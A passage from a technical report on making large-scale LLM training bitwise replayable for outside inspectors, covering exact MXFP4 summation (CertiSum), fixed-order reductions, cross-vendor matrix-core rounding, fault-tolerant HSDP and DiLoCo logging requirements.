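Entries that fail all three checks may still be correct, but CertiSum can't prove it, so it recomputes them from the same 4-bit inputs. It can split the sum into chunks short enough to pass the check, or add in FP64, which holds every whole number up to 2⁵³. As a last resort, it uses a wide integer made up of eighteen 32-bit pieces.

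In four test configurations, the ordinary matrix product handled 89 to 99 per cent of the linear layers' forward-pass outputs, and CertiSum repaired fewer than 1 per cent of these. Attention and nearly all weight gradients, which together account for 46 to 68 per cent of the matrix arithmetic in a training step, go straight to the exact methods because their sums rarely pass the exactness check. The idea that the GPU's own sums are usually exact already therefore applies mostly to the forward pass.

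### Merging partial sums

When a layout splits a sum over several GPUs, each GPU keeps its partial sum as an unrounded whole number. The GPUs check that the total will fit, add the partial sums as 32-bit integers or in FP64, and round only the final result. Rounding earlier could make the result depend on the layout again. For example, if one GPU has 2²⁴ + 1 and another has −2²⁴, the exact sum is 1, but rounding the first number to FP32 before adding gives 0.

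An inspector replaying a run like Llama 3 405B could then add each replica's gradient to a running total as soon as it was ready, instead of storing gradient chunks or running replicas twice to follow the order of a ring.

Exact addition helps only if every layout adds the same terms, but a layout can change the terms by changing how numbers are grouped into blocks. The scale of a block depends on its largest number. If that number is 6, the scale is 1 and a 0.7 in the same block becomes 0.5. If the largest number is 0.75, the scale is 1/8 and the 0.7 becomes 0.75. When two GPUs each hold 48 numbers of a row of 96 and form blocks from their own share, the 49th number starts a new block, whereas on a single GPU it would belong to the block that starts with the 33rd. It can therefore get a different scale and round to a different 4-bit number before the GPU adds anything.

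CertiSum therefore assigns each number to a block by its position in the whole matrix, and every split has to fall on a multiple of 32. This rule applies to tensor shards, context chunks, micro-batches and the shares of data-parallel ranks. Meta's layout for Llama 3 405B would meet the condition in its feed-forward layers, where each shard has 6,656 values, and in its context chunks of 4,096 tokens.

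Attention needs an extra step because it divides a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' value vectors by the sum of the weights. Ordinary kernels go through the tokens in blocks, keep track of the highest score so far, and rescale their partial sums whenever a block raises it. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the rescaling adds a rounding to every element of the output at each block boundary, so the result depends on where the blocks begin and end.

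CertiSum replaces the running maximum with a reference from two fixed blocks of each row, the first block and the one containing the current token. It drops blocks whose weights are negligible compared with this reference. Each GPU then keeps two exact sums, one of the weighted values and one of the weights. If one GPU's sums are 4 and 3 and another's are 6 and 5, the merged result is (4 + 6) / (3 + 5) = 1.25. CertiSum rounds this quotient only once. To round correctly, it multiplies the midpoint between the two nearest FP32 numbers by the denominator and compares the product exactly with the numerator.

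This scheme does not cover the gradient norm, the loss or the number by which the run divides its gradients, all of which involve sums or divisions that can round. The software must either compute them exactly too or follow the same fixed order in every layout. For instance, a run that averages over six replicas must divide the finished total by six, because dividing each replica's share first would round before the sum.

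### Two makes of chip and four changes of layout

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, starting from the published weights. They used one GPU and four GPUs on each platform, and trained separately on web text and computer code. With CertiSum, the losses were identical at every step, and so were the fingerprints of the training state and the hashes of the final weights and optimizer averages.

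In the comparison runs, which used ordinary MXFP4 training and each vendor's own matrix library, the two makes of chip gave different results from the first step. The median difference in the loss was 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on code, and the largest was 20 per cent.

The four GPUs in this test used a form of tensor parallelism that doesn't split any sum across GPUs. Each GPU computed complete entries for its share of the output, and each attention head stayed on one GPU. On the same make of chip, the ordinary version also gave the same losses on one GPU and on four. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that CertiSum gives the same results on both chips, but it provides little evidence about whether CertiSum handles the partial sums of tensor parallelism.

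A second experiment, on AMD chips only, tested changes of layout directly. Every 40 steps, the run saved a checkpoint and continued in another layout. Every step used four sequences of 4,096 tokens.

| Part of the run | Layout | Sums split between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One GPU | None |
| 2 | Four data-parallel GPUs (DP4) | Weight gradients |
| 3 | Two context-parallel GPUs (CP2) | Attention and weight gradients |
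| 4 | Four tensor-parallel GPUs (TP4) | None, if set up as in the first experiment |
| 5 | Two data-parallel GPUs (DP2) | Weight gradients |

With CertiSum, the loss matched that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU at all 200 steps, and the checkpointed weights and optimizer averages matched those of a one-GPU control run bit for bit. The ordinary version diverged at step 41, just after the first change of layout, and its loss eventually differed by up to 4.2 per cent on web text and 3.0 per cent on code. Stopping and resuming on a single GPU changed nothing in either version, so the change of layout must have caused the divergence.

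This is the kind of test that Open-1B lacked. It covers data and context parallelism. The paper describes its tensor-parallel setup as the one from the first experiment, so the fourth part of the run probably split no sums either.

The proof also covers tensor-parallel partial sums, and there is some indirect evidence that CertiSum works for them in practice. When the researchers moved a training run from two tensor-parallel GPUs to four, some of the predicted tokens changed with ordinary arithmetic, but none changed with CertiSum. However, they don't say how that run divided its matrices, and changing the number of GPUs can alter the order of addition inside each GPU even if no sum is split across GPUs. A replay that merged the eight tensor shards of a run like Llama 3 405B would depend on CertiSum handling split sums, which has not been tested directly.

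A smaller experiment illustrates why a deterministic mode is not enough for such changes. The model answered 32 questions one at a time, then in batches of four on one GPU, and finally in the same batches on four GPUs. Deterministic BF16 gave the same answers whenever a setup was repeated. But compared with answering one question at a time, three answers changed with batches on one GPU and seven changed with batches on four GPUs. Ordinary MXFP4 changed all 32 answers on four GPUs, while CertiSum changed none.

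### The price of exact sums

For larger inputs, with 16,384 tokens in a step or on each data-parallel GPU, CertiSum made training steps 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than the same MXFP4 software without exact sums. For smaller inputs, the range was 15.4 to 77.3 per cent. The researchers measured this on AMD chips, with three models of 8 to 14 billion weights, and give no timings for NVIDIA chips. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-8B, where a ratio below 1 means that CertiSum was faster.

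| Layout | Tokens per step | CertiSum, ms per step | Time relative to inexact MXFP4 | Relative to BF16 | Relative to deterministic BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 16,384 | 823 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four data-parallel GPUs | 65,536 | 1,024 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Four context-parallel GPUs | 16,384 | 540 | 1.39 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Four tensor-parallel GPUs | 16,384 | 562 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
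| Four tensor-parallel GPUs | 4,096 | 221 | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

At the larger inputs, CertiSum was up to 1.24 times as fast as BF16 and never noticeably slower. A developer who moves from BF16 to MXFP4 could therefore get exact sums without losing speed, but one who already trains in a 4-bit format would lose much of the speed gained from that format. For small inputs with tensor parallelism, CertiSum was 5 to 36 per cent slower than BF16, probably because each check has a fixed overhead that matters more when the matrices are small.

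The advantage over deterministic BF16, up to 1.70 times, may be smaller for large developers. In the one-GPU test, PyTorch's deterministic mode made BF16 training about 19 per cent slower, but ByteDance reports almost no slowdown from its own deterministic kernels.

The overhead also depends on the training text. Switching from web text to code lengthened CertiSum's steps by 16 to 22 per cent and changed the other two versions' step times by less than half a per cent. Code led to more recomputation and exact arithmetic. All the tests started from trained models, so the overhead might differ in the first weeks of training, when the numbers in a model are distributed differently.

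### Fixing one order across layouts

Instead of making sums exact, software can compute them in one order that all layouts share. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, do this for tensor parallelism with a method they call TBIK. They cut each long sum into equal pieces and add the pieces in a fixed binary tree. For eight pieces p₀ to p₇, the order is

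((p₀ + p₁) + (p₂ + p₃)) + ((p₄ + p₅) + (p₆ + p₇)).

A single GPU does all seven additions. With two GPUs, each adds up half of the pieces, and a custom all-reduce does the last addition. With eight GPUs, each computes one piece, and the all-reduce does all seven additions. The tree is the same in every case, so the rounding is too. The number of GPUs must be a power of two for the tree to split evenly.

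Zhang and colleagues ran four models with 7 to 32 billion weights on up to eight GPUs at three batch sizes. In one benchmark, across twelve configurations of ordinary BF16, Qwen3-8B gave twelve different outputs to the typical question. With kernels that only removed the effect of batch size, it still gave nearly eight. Adding TBIK reduced the number to one in every test.

TBIK and the batch-size kernels together made inference 22 to 63 per cent slower, with TBIK accounting for 5 to 30 percentage points of this. These figures are similar to CertiSum's but not directly comparable, because they are for inference relative to ordinary BF16, while CertiSum's are for training relative to inexact MXFP4.

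If the developer and the inspector both used TBIK, the inspector could replay the forward pass of a run on eight tensor shards using only four, two or one. But Zhang and colleagues compared only the models' outputs and probabilities. They connected TBIK to a training program, which then computed the same probabilities as the inference software, but they report no test of gradients or updated weights across layouts. Replaying a full training step would also require the same fixed tree in the backward pass and in the gradient sums over replicas.

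Exact summation is older than either method. ExBLAS, a library from 2015, adds FP64 numbers in an accumulator wide enough to hold any intermediate result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* gives the width needed for a sum of FP64 products as 4,288 bits. The wide accumulator makes matrix products up to 16 times slower, according to Rhyner and colleagues. Another library, ReproBLAS, also makes sums independent of the order of addition, but it runs on CPUs, with an estimated slowdown of 1.2 to 1.6 times. CertiSum rarely uses its widest fallback, which needs only 576 bits because MXFP4 covers a much narrower range of numbers than FP64.

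### The same order on another make of chip

A fixed order gives the same bits only if the hardware carries out each addition in the same way. NVIDIA's tensor cores and AMD's matrix cores, the specialized circuits that multiply matrices, do not follow the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. Each instruction adds several products to the running total at once and rounds the result. As *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains, software can chain many of these instructions but can't change the order of addition within one.

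The manufacturers don't document the details, so researchers infer them from the results of test inputs. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reports that even successive generations of NVIDIA chips give different results for the same instruction. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) extends the work to AMD and compares the two makers. The table lists two of the differences for BF16 inputs.

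| Chip | Products added in one step | Rounding of the result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | Towards zero |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | Towards zero |
| AMD MI100 | 2 | To the nearest |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | To the nearest |

Suppose the running total is 2²⁴, and the first and ninth of the next 16 products are 1 and the rest are 0. An H100 and an MI300X both go through the products from left to right, but the H100 adds all 16 in one step and gets 2²⁴ + 2. The MI300X adds the first eight and rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, then does the same with the other eight, so its total is still 2²⁴.

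The results can differ even if the chips add the same number of products at a time. If the next product is 3, the exact total 2²⁴ + 3 lies halfway between two FP32 numbers. An A100 rounds it down to 2²⁴ + 2, and an MI300X rounds it up to 2²⁴ + 4. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software control can make such results agree across devices. A developer could avoid the matrix circuits, but would probably see a slowdown like that of Open-1B's reproducible BF16 kernels.

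In principle, an inspector could also imitate the developer's chip in software. Khattak and colleagues built models of three generations of AMD circuits and compared them with the real chips on millions of random inputs. Their first model of the newest generation was wrong for about one input in a million in two of the number formats. That error rate would ruin a replay, since a training step involves billions of such sums. The final version matched the chips on every input tested, 10 million for most formats. But the software took about 13 minutes to compute a million short sums, which is far too slow for a replay.

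These measurements don't cover 4-bit formats or AMD's MI350X, the chip used in the CertiSum experiments. But different ways of adding can change 4-bit results too. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives an example in which NVIDIA's library returned 0.1630859375, while software that first converted the same 4-bit numbers to FP32 returned 0.162109375, the next BF16 number below.

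CertiSum avoids most of these differences by keeping every partial sum a whole number small enough to store exactly, so the chip has nothing to round. Neither the way the chip groups the products nor its rounding rule then affects the result. Rhyner and colleagues point out that this assumes the circuit keeps at least 24 binary digits when it lines up the numbers for an addition. That assumption has to be tested for each type of chip.

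*FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), which uses similar exact sums for other calculations, finds that NVIDIA doesn't document this property for the B200 and B300. It held in a bitwise test on a B200, but the paper reports no such test for the B300. Exact sums of this kind would fail on older chips such as the H100, because their circuits for 8-bit numbers keep only about 13 binary places.

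Exact sums alone don't guarantee that chips from different makers will produce the same results. Functions such as exponentials can also return different last bits on different chips, so the researchers gave both platforms the same lookup tables for some functions and explicit rounding rules for the loss and the optimizer. To check an NVIDIA run on AMD machines, an inspector would need all of these definitions, and the developer would have to have trained with them.

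### From four GPUs to a large run

The experiments used at most four GPUs and dense models with 8 to 14 billion weights, far below the scale of Llama 3 405B or DeepSeek V4. The sums grow with batch size because each weight's gradient adds up one product per token. In MXFP4, a product can be as large as 144 units even if all the scales are equal. For a batch of 16.8 million tokens, as in Llama 3 405B, the total could reach 2.4 billion, which is more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. FP64 has enough room for this and for considerable differences in scale, but the GPUs would have to send twice as many bytes as for FP32 gradients. Rhyner and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this extra traffic on a network of thousands of GPUs.

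The paper doesn't test pipeline parallelism, which should cause little trouble because it splits hardly any sums. Mixture-of-experts layers are harder to predict. Exact sums would give the router the same scores in every layout, so a close decision between two experts would no longer depend on rounding. But an expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, and with expert parallelism these come from several ranks. The software would have to put them in the same order in every layout before dividing them into blocks of 32, and the paper doesn't define such an order. Rules that each machine applies only to its own tokens would still make the result depend on the layout.

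CertiSum would need more compute for wider number formats. Its approach would work in principle for MXFP8, the 8-bit relative of MXFP4, but fewer sums would pass the quick checks, so it would have to use its slower exact methods more often. The closer relatives MXFP6 and NVIDIA's NVFP4 would need their own bounds and kernels, which Rhyner and colleagues haven't built.

An inspector can't introduce exact sums after an ordinary run, because the run's weights already contain rounding errors. The developer has to use CertiSum from the first step that an inspector might want to check, and has to note this in the record of the run.

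## Fault-tolerant training at 100,000 GPUs: replaying a run whose workers come and go

Exact sums make the order of addition irrelevant, but a missing term still changes the result. On the largest clusters, machines fail many times a day. If the run continues without a failed machine, the next gradient covers less data. An inspector who replays that step as if the full cluster took part will then get different weights, whatever arithmetic the software uses.

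### How often a large run stops

Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, an average of one every 2.78 hours. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping jobs running through interruptions, gives 2.7 hours. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Meta had planned the other 47, some to change the run's configuration or dataset. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

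Other runs did even better. ByteDance reached 97 per cent over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), and a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs reached 95 to 97 per cent. But in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) expect the share of time spent training to fall sharply at 100,000 GPUs. They estimate that a run of that size fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 per cent. Reconnecting the GPUs alone takes about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000.

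Their estimate is the most pessimistic of several published figures. The table shows the others scaled to 100,000 GPUs, assuming eight GPUs per server and a failure rate proportional to the number of GPUs.

| Source | Published figure | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate | One failure every 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| *MCCL* (2026), a paper on a communication library | One failure per network link every 5 years, counting links only | 26 minutes |
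| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | One interruption every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs | 27 minutes |
| Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* | One failure per H100 every 50,000 hours | 30 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 50 minutes |

A run that failed every 50 minutes and took 10 minutes to restart would still train 80 per cent of the time. Epoch AI, a research institute, concludes that failures will not limit the size of training runs, although it focuses on the time needed to save checkpoints rather than to restart.

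The 44 per cent also leaves out the steps that a run repeats after returning to its last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every K steps, a run repeats (K − 1)/2 steps on average after each failure, according to *PHOENIX* (2026). Meta usually saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so the run would repeat 16.5 minutes of work on average. It would complete only 24 steps in the 8 minutes between a restart and the next failure, so it would rarely reach its next checkpoint.

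### Continuing without a failed replica

Meta designed fault-tolerant HSDP (hybrid sharded data parallelism) to handle GPU failures during training. Each replica spans thousands of GPUs, and the replicas communicate through only one collective, an all-reduce of the gradients between GPUs in the same position in each replica. If a GPU fails, only its replica has to leave the run.

NCCL can't add or remove members while a job is running, so Salpekar and colleagues wrote their own all-reduce, in which CPUs manage the connections and GPUs move and add the data. A failure then leads to the following steps:

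1. The GPUs that were exchanging gradients with the failed replica wait 60 seconds and then give up.
2. In each surviving replica, a leader asks the other GPUs whether they have finished the exchange. If all have, the replica updates its weights and moves on. If not, it discards its gradients and prepares to repeat the step.
3. All replicas report the number of their next step. Those with the highest number, n, train step n. Any replica that is behind copies the state from the end of step n − 1 from an up-to-date replica in the meantime.
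4. At the end of step n, the replica that was behind contributes a gradient of zeros. It receives the same sum as the others, makes the same update, and trains step n + 1 with them.

A repaired replica returns through steps 3 and 4. It doesn't have to repeat the training it missed, because any machine with the weights from before a step and the summed gradient can compute the weights after it.

The surviving replicas are sometimes at different steps. In an example from Salpekar and colleagues, replica 0 of four fails during step 99. Replica 1 has finished the exchange and goes on to step 100, but replicas 2 and 3 have not finished it. They copy replica 1's state and contribute zeros, so the update at step 100 uses only replica 1's data.

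The only full-scale test used 98,304 H100 GPUs, split into 12 replicas of 8,192 across four buildings, to train a model with several trillion weights. When the researchers killed one replica, the run took about three minutes to handle the failure and repeat the step. This included the 60-second timeout, 45 seconds caused by a system that smooths the data centre's power use, and 45 seconds caused by a bug. The other 11 replicas then trained at normal speed until the failed one returned, and its return delayed the run by another 100 seconds.

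Salpekar and colleagues put the total delay at three minutes and the effective training time at

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 per cent.

The run trains with all 12 replicas for 8 of the 18 minutes and with 11 for another 7, which leaves 3 minutes for delays. (The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68 per cent.) But the measured delays add up to 4.7 minutes, which gives about 72 per cent. Three minutes is realistic only if the fixes for the two 45-second delays work, and these had not yet been tested at full scale.

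Salpekar and colleagues tested how missing replicas affect model quality by training mixture-of-experts models with three billion active weights on 500 billion tokens, using 256 GPUs. In the harshest setting, three replicas went missing twice in 11,000 steps, for 4,000 steps each time. The loss and the scores on four sets of test questions fluctuated but were ultimately indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations. At 100,000 GPUs, a new failure would instead occur about every 54 steps, and each replica would be missing for about 30 steps. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that results from small tests may not carry over to full scale.

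### What the log must hold

A run like this changes its batch size and its gradient sum many times a day. To replay any part of it, an inspector needs a log that records the following for every step.

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Attempt and parent checkpoint | After a rollback, the same step number occurs twice |
| Contributing replicas, in ring order | They determine the terms of the gradient sum and how the run groups them |
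| Divisor of the sum | With 11 of 12 replicas, dividing by 12 instead of 11 makes the gradient 8 per cent smaller |
| Data position of every replica | Replicas that were absent are behind in their data |
| Layout, software version and settings | Developers change them during a run |
| Learning rate | It may depend on the number of healthy replicas |
| Whether the run applied the update | Some runs skip updates after an extreme gradient, as Open-1B did |
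| State hash | The inspector compares the replay with it |
| Steps that the run computed and later discarded | They account for chip time that left no trace in the weights |

The log also has to record whether a replica contributed zeros or was absent. Adding zero never causes rounding, but a replica that contributes zeros still counts as a member of the ring, and the number of members determines where the ring divides the gradient. For example, in a gradient of 1,320 entries, entry 115 is in the second portion with twelve members and in the first with eleven, so its sum can round differently.

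A replica's position in the data depends on how many steps it has missed as well as on the step number. Meta requires the run to train on every batch exactly once, so a returning replica continues with the batch where it stopped. A replica that misses 30 steps stays 30 batches behind the others for the rest of the run. Salpekar and colleagues save the data positions of all GPUs in a small file at every step. For an inspection, the developer would have to keep every version of this file.

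Discarded steps do not affect the final model, but they matter for the kind of chip-hour bookkeeping that Scher and Thiergart propose. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs trains effectively for 80 per cent of the time, the other 20 per cent is equivalent to 20,000 GPUs running continuously. A developer could blame failures for all of that lost time and use part of it for an undeclared run. An inspector can replay discarded steps if the log includes their hashes. Idle time leaves nothing to replay, so the inspector would need other evidence, such as measurements of network traffic or power use.

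### A failure at step 1,040

A hypothetical run has the layout of Llama 3 405B, in which 128 replicas process 16 sequences each. It has no fault-tolerant all-reduce and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. During step 1,040, machines in eight replicas fail. The developer resumes from the step 1,000 checkpoint with the remaining 120 replicas.

| Attempt | Steps | Replicas | Sequences per step | Starting state | Part of the final model's history? |
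|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 1,000 | 128 | 2,048 | Initial weights | Yes |
| A | 1,001 to 1,039 | 128 | 2,048 | A, after step 1,000 | No |
| A | 1,040 (unfinished) | 128 | 2,048 | A, after step 1,039 | No |
| B | From 1,001 | 120 | 1,920 | A, after step 1,000 | Yes |

The run computed steps 1,001 to 1,039 twice, and only the results from attempt B led to the final model. An inspector who wants to replay steps 1,030 to 1,050 therefore needs the state after step 1,029 of attempt B. Nobody saved that state, so the replay has to start from the checkpoint at step 1,000 and cover 50 steps instead of 21. At the 6.2 seconds per replica estimated earlier for Llama 3 405B, 128 GPUs take 12.4 minutes to replay a step with 120 replicas and a little over 10 hours to replay all 50 steps.

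The inspector also needs the list of the 120 replicas, the new divisor and the data position. Suppose all replicas read from one shared stream of text, as in Open-1B, and attempt B restarts from the position saved in the checkpoint. By the start of step 1,030, attempt B has completed 29 steps and read 29 × 1,920 = 55,680 sequences since the checkpoint. An inspector who assumed 2,048 sequences per step would start 3,712 sequences too far into the stream and train on the wrong text.

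Suppose the developer's log lists one hash per step number and keeps the first one it receives. It then contains attempt A's hashes for steps 1,001 to 1,039 and attempt B's from step 1,040 on. The inspector replays with 128 replicas and matches the log for 39 steps, but fails to match it at step 1,040. The inspector would see the same pattern if the developer had continued with weights from a different run. The developer is honest, but the log doesn't record that attempt B started from the checkpoint at step 1,000 with fewer replicas, which would explain the mismatch.

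A log that keeps only the last hash for each step avoids this problem. But if the log doesn't record the number of replicas, the inspector will use 128 replicas and the replay will fail at step 1,001.

With fixed logical workers, as in EasyScale, the remaining machines would have taken over the missing share and the batch would have stayed the same. But eight of the 120 replicas would have done double work while the other 112 waited, so every step would have taken about twice as long. With fault-tolerant HSDP, the surviving replicas would have repeated step 1,040 and continued without a rollback, and the run's history would have been a single sequence of steps with a changing list of contributing replicas.

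Replaying such a run requires enough hardware for one replica. In Meta's test that is 8,192 GPUs, unless the inspector can merge pipeline stages or imitate some of the ranks. Running the test's 12 replicas in turn is easier than running the 128 of Llama 3 405B. To follow the ring's order of addition, the inspector has to store 5.5 gradients, compared with 63.5 for Llama 3.

### Groups that synchronize only occasionally

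The replicas in fault-tolerant HSDP still exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers proposed in 2023, lets groups of machines train separately for many steps. The groups, called learners, start from the same weights. Each learner takes H steps with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam on its own share of the data. The run then compares the learners' weights with the shared starting weights and averages the differences:

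Δ = ((w − w₁) + (w − w₂) + … + (w − w_M)) / M,

where w is the starting value of a weight, w₁ to w_M are its values after H steps, and M is the number of learners. If a weight starts at 1.00 and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the differences are 0.10 and 0.06 and Δ is 0.08. A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient, updates the shared weights, and sends them to all learners.

Between synchronizations, no learner depends on any other. An inspector can load one learner's starting state, repeat its H steps, and compare the result with the record. With eight learners, the replay needs at most an eighth of the original cluster. In ordinary data parallelism, replicas are independent only within a single step.

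The synchronization is also easy to check, because it involves only a few operations per weight. But the inspector needs the weights each learner brought to it, not just their hashes. For a model with 405 billion weights in FP32 and eight learners, that is 13 terabytes per synchronization. Checking the synchronization also rules out an undeclared ninth learner. Replaying one of the eight learners checks only an eighth of the work.

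A replay of a DiLoCo run has to use the same number of learners as the original. In ordinary data-parallel training, splitting a batch over a different number of replicas affects only rounding. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) points out that changing the number of replicas in DiLoCo does not give a mathematically equivalent run, because each replica trains independently, so an inspector who merged two learners would be running a different algorithm.

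Newer versions make the learners less independent. In *Streaming DiLoCo*, the run divides the model's weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different steps, so the network never has to carry the whole model at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also removes the need for learners to keep pace with one another. A central program, the syncer, collects a fragment from whichever learners are ready and sends back the merged version. In the paper's experiments, the model has 24 fragments, and each learner sends and receives one at every step.

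A learner's steps therefore depend on the fragments it has received and the exact steps at which it applied them. An inspector can still replay the learner alone, but needs a copy of those fragments. Over 24 steps, the fragments add up to one complete set of weights.

The timing depends on network delays and failures, so Douillard and colleagues record it on an "event tape". At every step, each worker logs a vector clock, which lists its own step number and the latest step number it has for every other worker. If learner 1 logs (50, 48, 49), it is at step 50, and the latest steps it has for learner 2 and the syncer are 48 and 49. The tape also records failures, recoveries, and the number of tokens each learner has processed. The syncer uses the token counts to weight the learners, so the counts serve the same purpose as the divisor in ordinary training.

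During a replay, the workers follow the tape instead of reacting to which workers are ready. Douillard and colleagues write that this guarantees bitwise identical training whatever happens to the hardware during the replay. The tape fixes the communication between workers but not the rounding inside a learner, so the guarantee also depends on deterministic kernels and an unchanged layout within each learner. The tape is still the closest published design to the log that an inspector would need. Workers save their checkpoints at slightly different moments, so a consistent starting state includes each learner, the syncer, and any messages still in transit between them.

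Douillard and colleagues used artificial tapes to simulate failures on far larger clusters than they had. They assumed that each chip fails once a year, about three times as often as the 18-minute estimate for 100,000 GPUs implies. The table shows results for a model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. Useful time is the share of cluster time spent on useful training, and the score averages seven language benchmarks.

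| Simulated chips | Useful time, data parallelism | Useful time, 8 learners | Score, data parallelism | Score, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 100% | 100% | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 69.7 | 69.8 |

The data-parallel runs in the table could already continue on fewer chips after a failure. Without that ability, their useful time at 150,000 chips would have been 72 per cent.

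Model quality was about the same, though not on every test. After some fine-tuning, the model trained with eight learners and simulated failures scored 18.3 on a knowledge benchmark and 28.7 on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 21.4 and 23.8 for data parallelism without failures. With 16 learners, the quality of a smaller model declined slightly.

Earlier work suggests that the method improves with model size. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), DiLoCo with two or more learners had a higher loss than data parallelism for most model sizes tested, but a lower loss at 4 and 10 billion weights. Douillard and colleagues found comparable quality up to 9 billion weights. These models are hundreds of times smaller than the one in Meta's test, so it is uncertain whether developers will use the method for their largest models.

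Two variations would make an inspector's work harder. Decoupled learners can run on different chips, and Douillard and colleagues mixed two generations of Google's TPUs in one run. The inspector would need both generations to replay all the learners. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the full synchronization with an approximate one, in which a missed exchange leaves the learners' weights further apart instead of aborting the round. The learners no longer start each round from the same weights, so the log has to hold each learner's starting state and a list of which exchanges succeeded.
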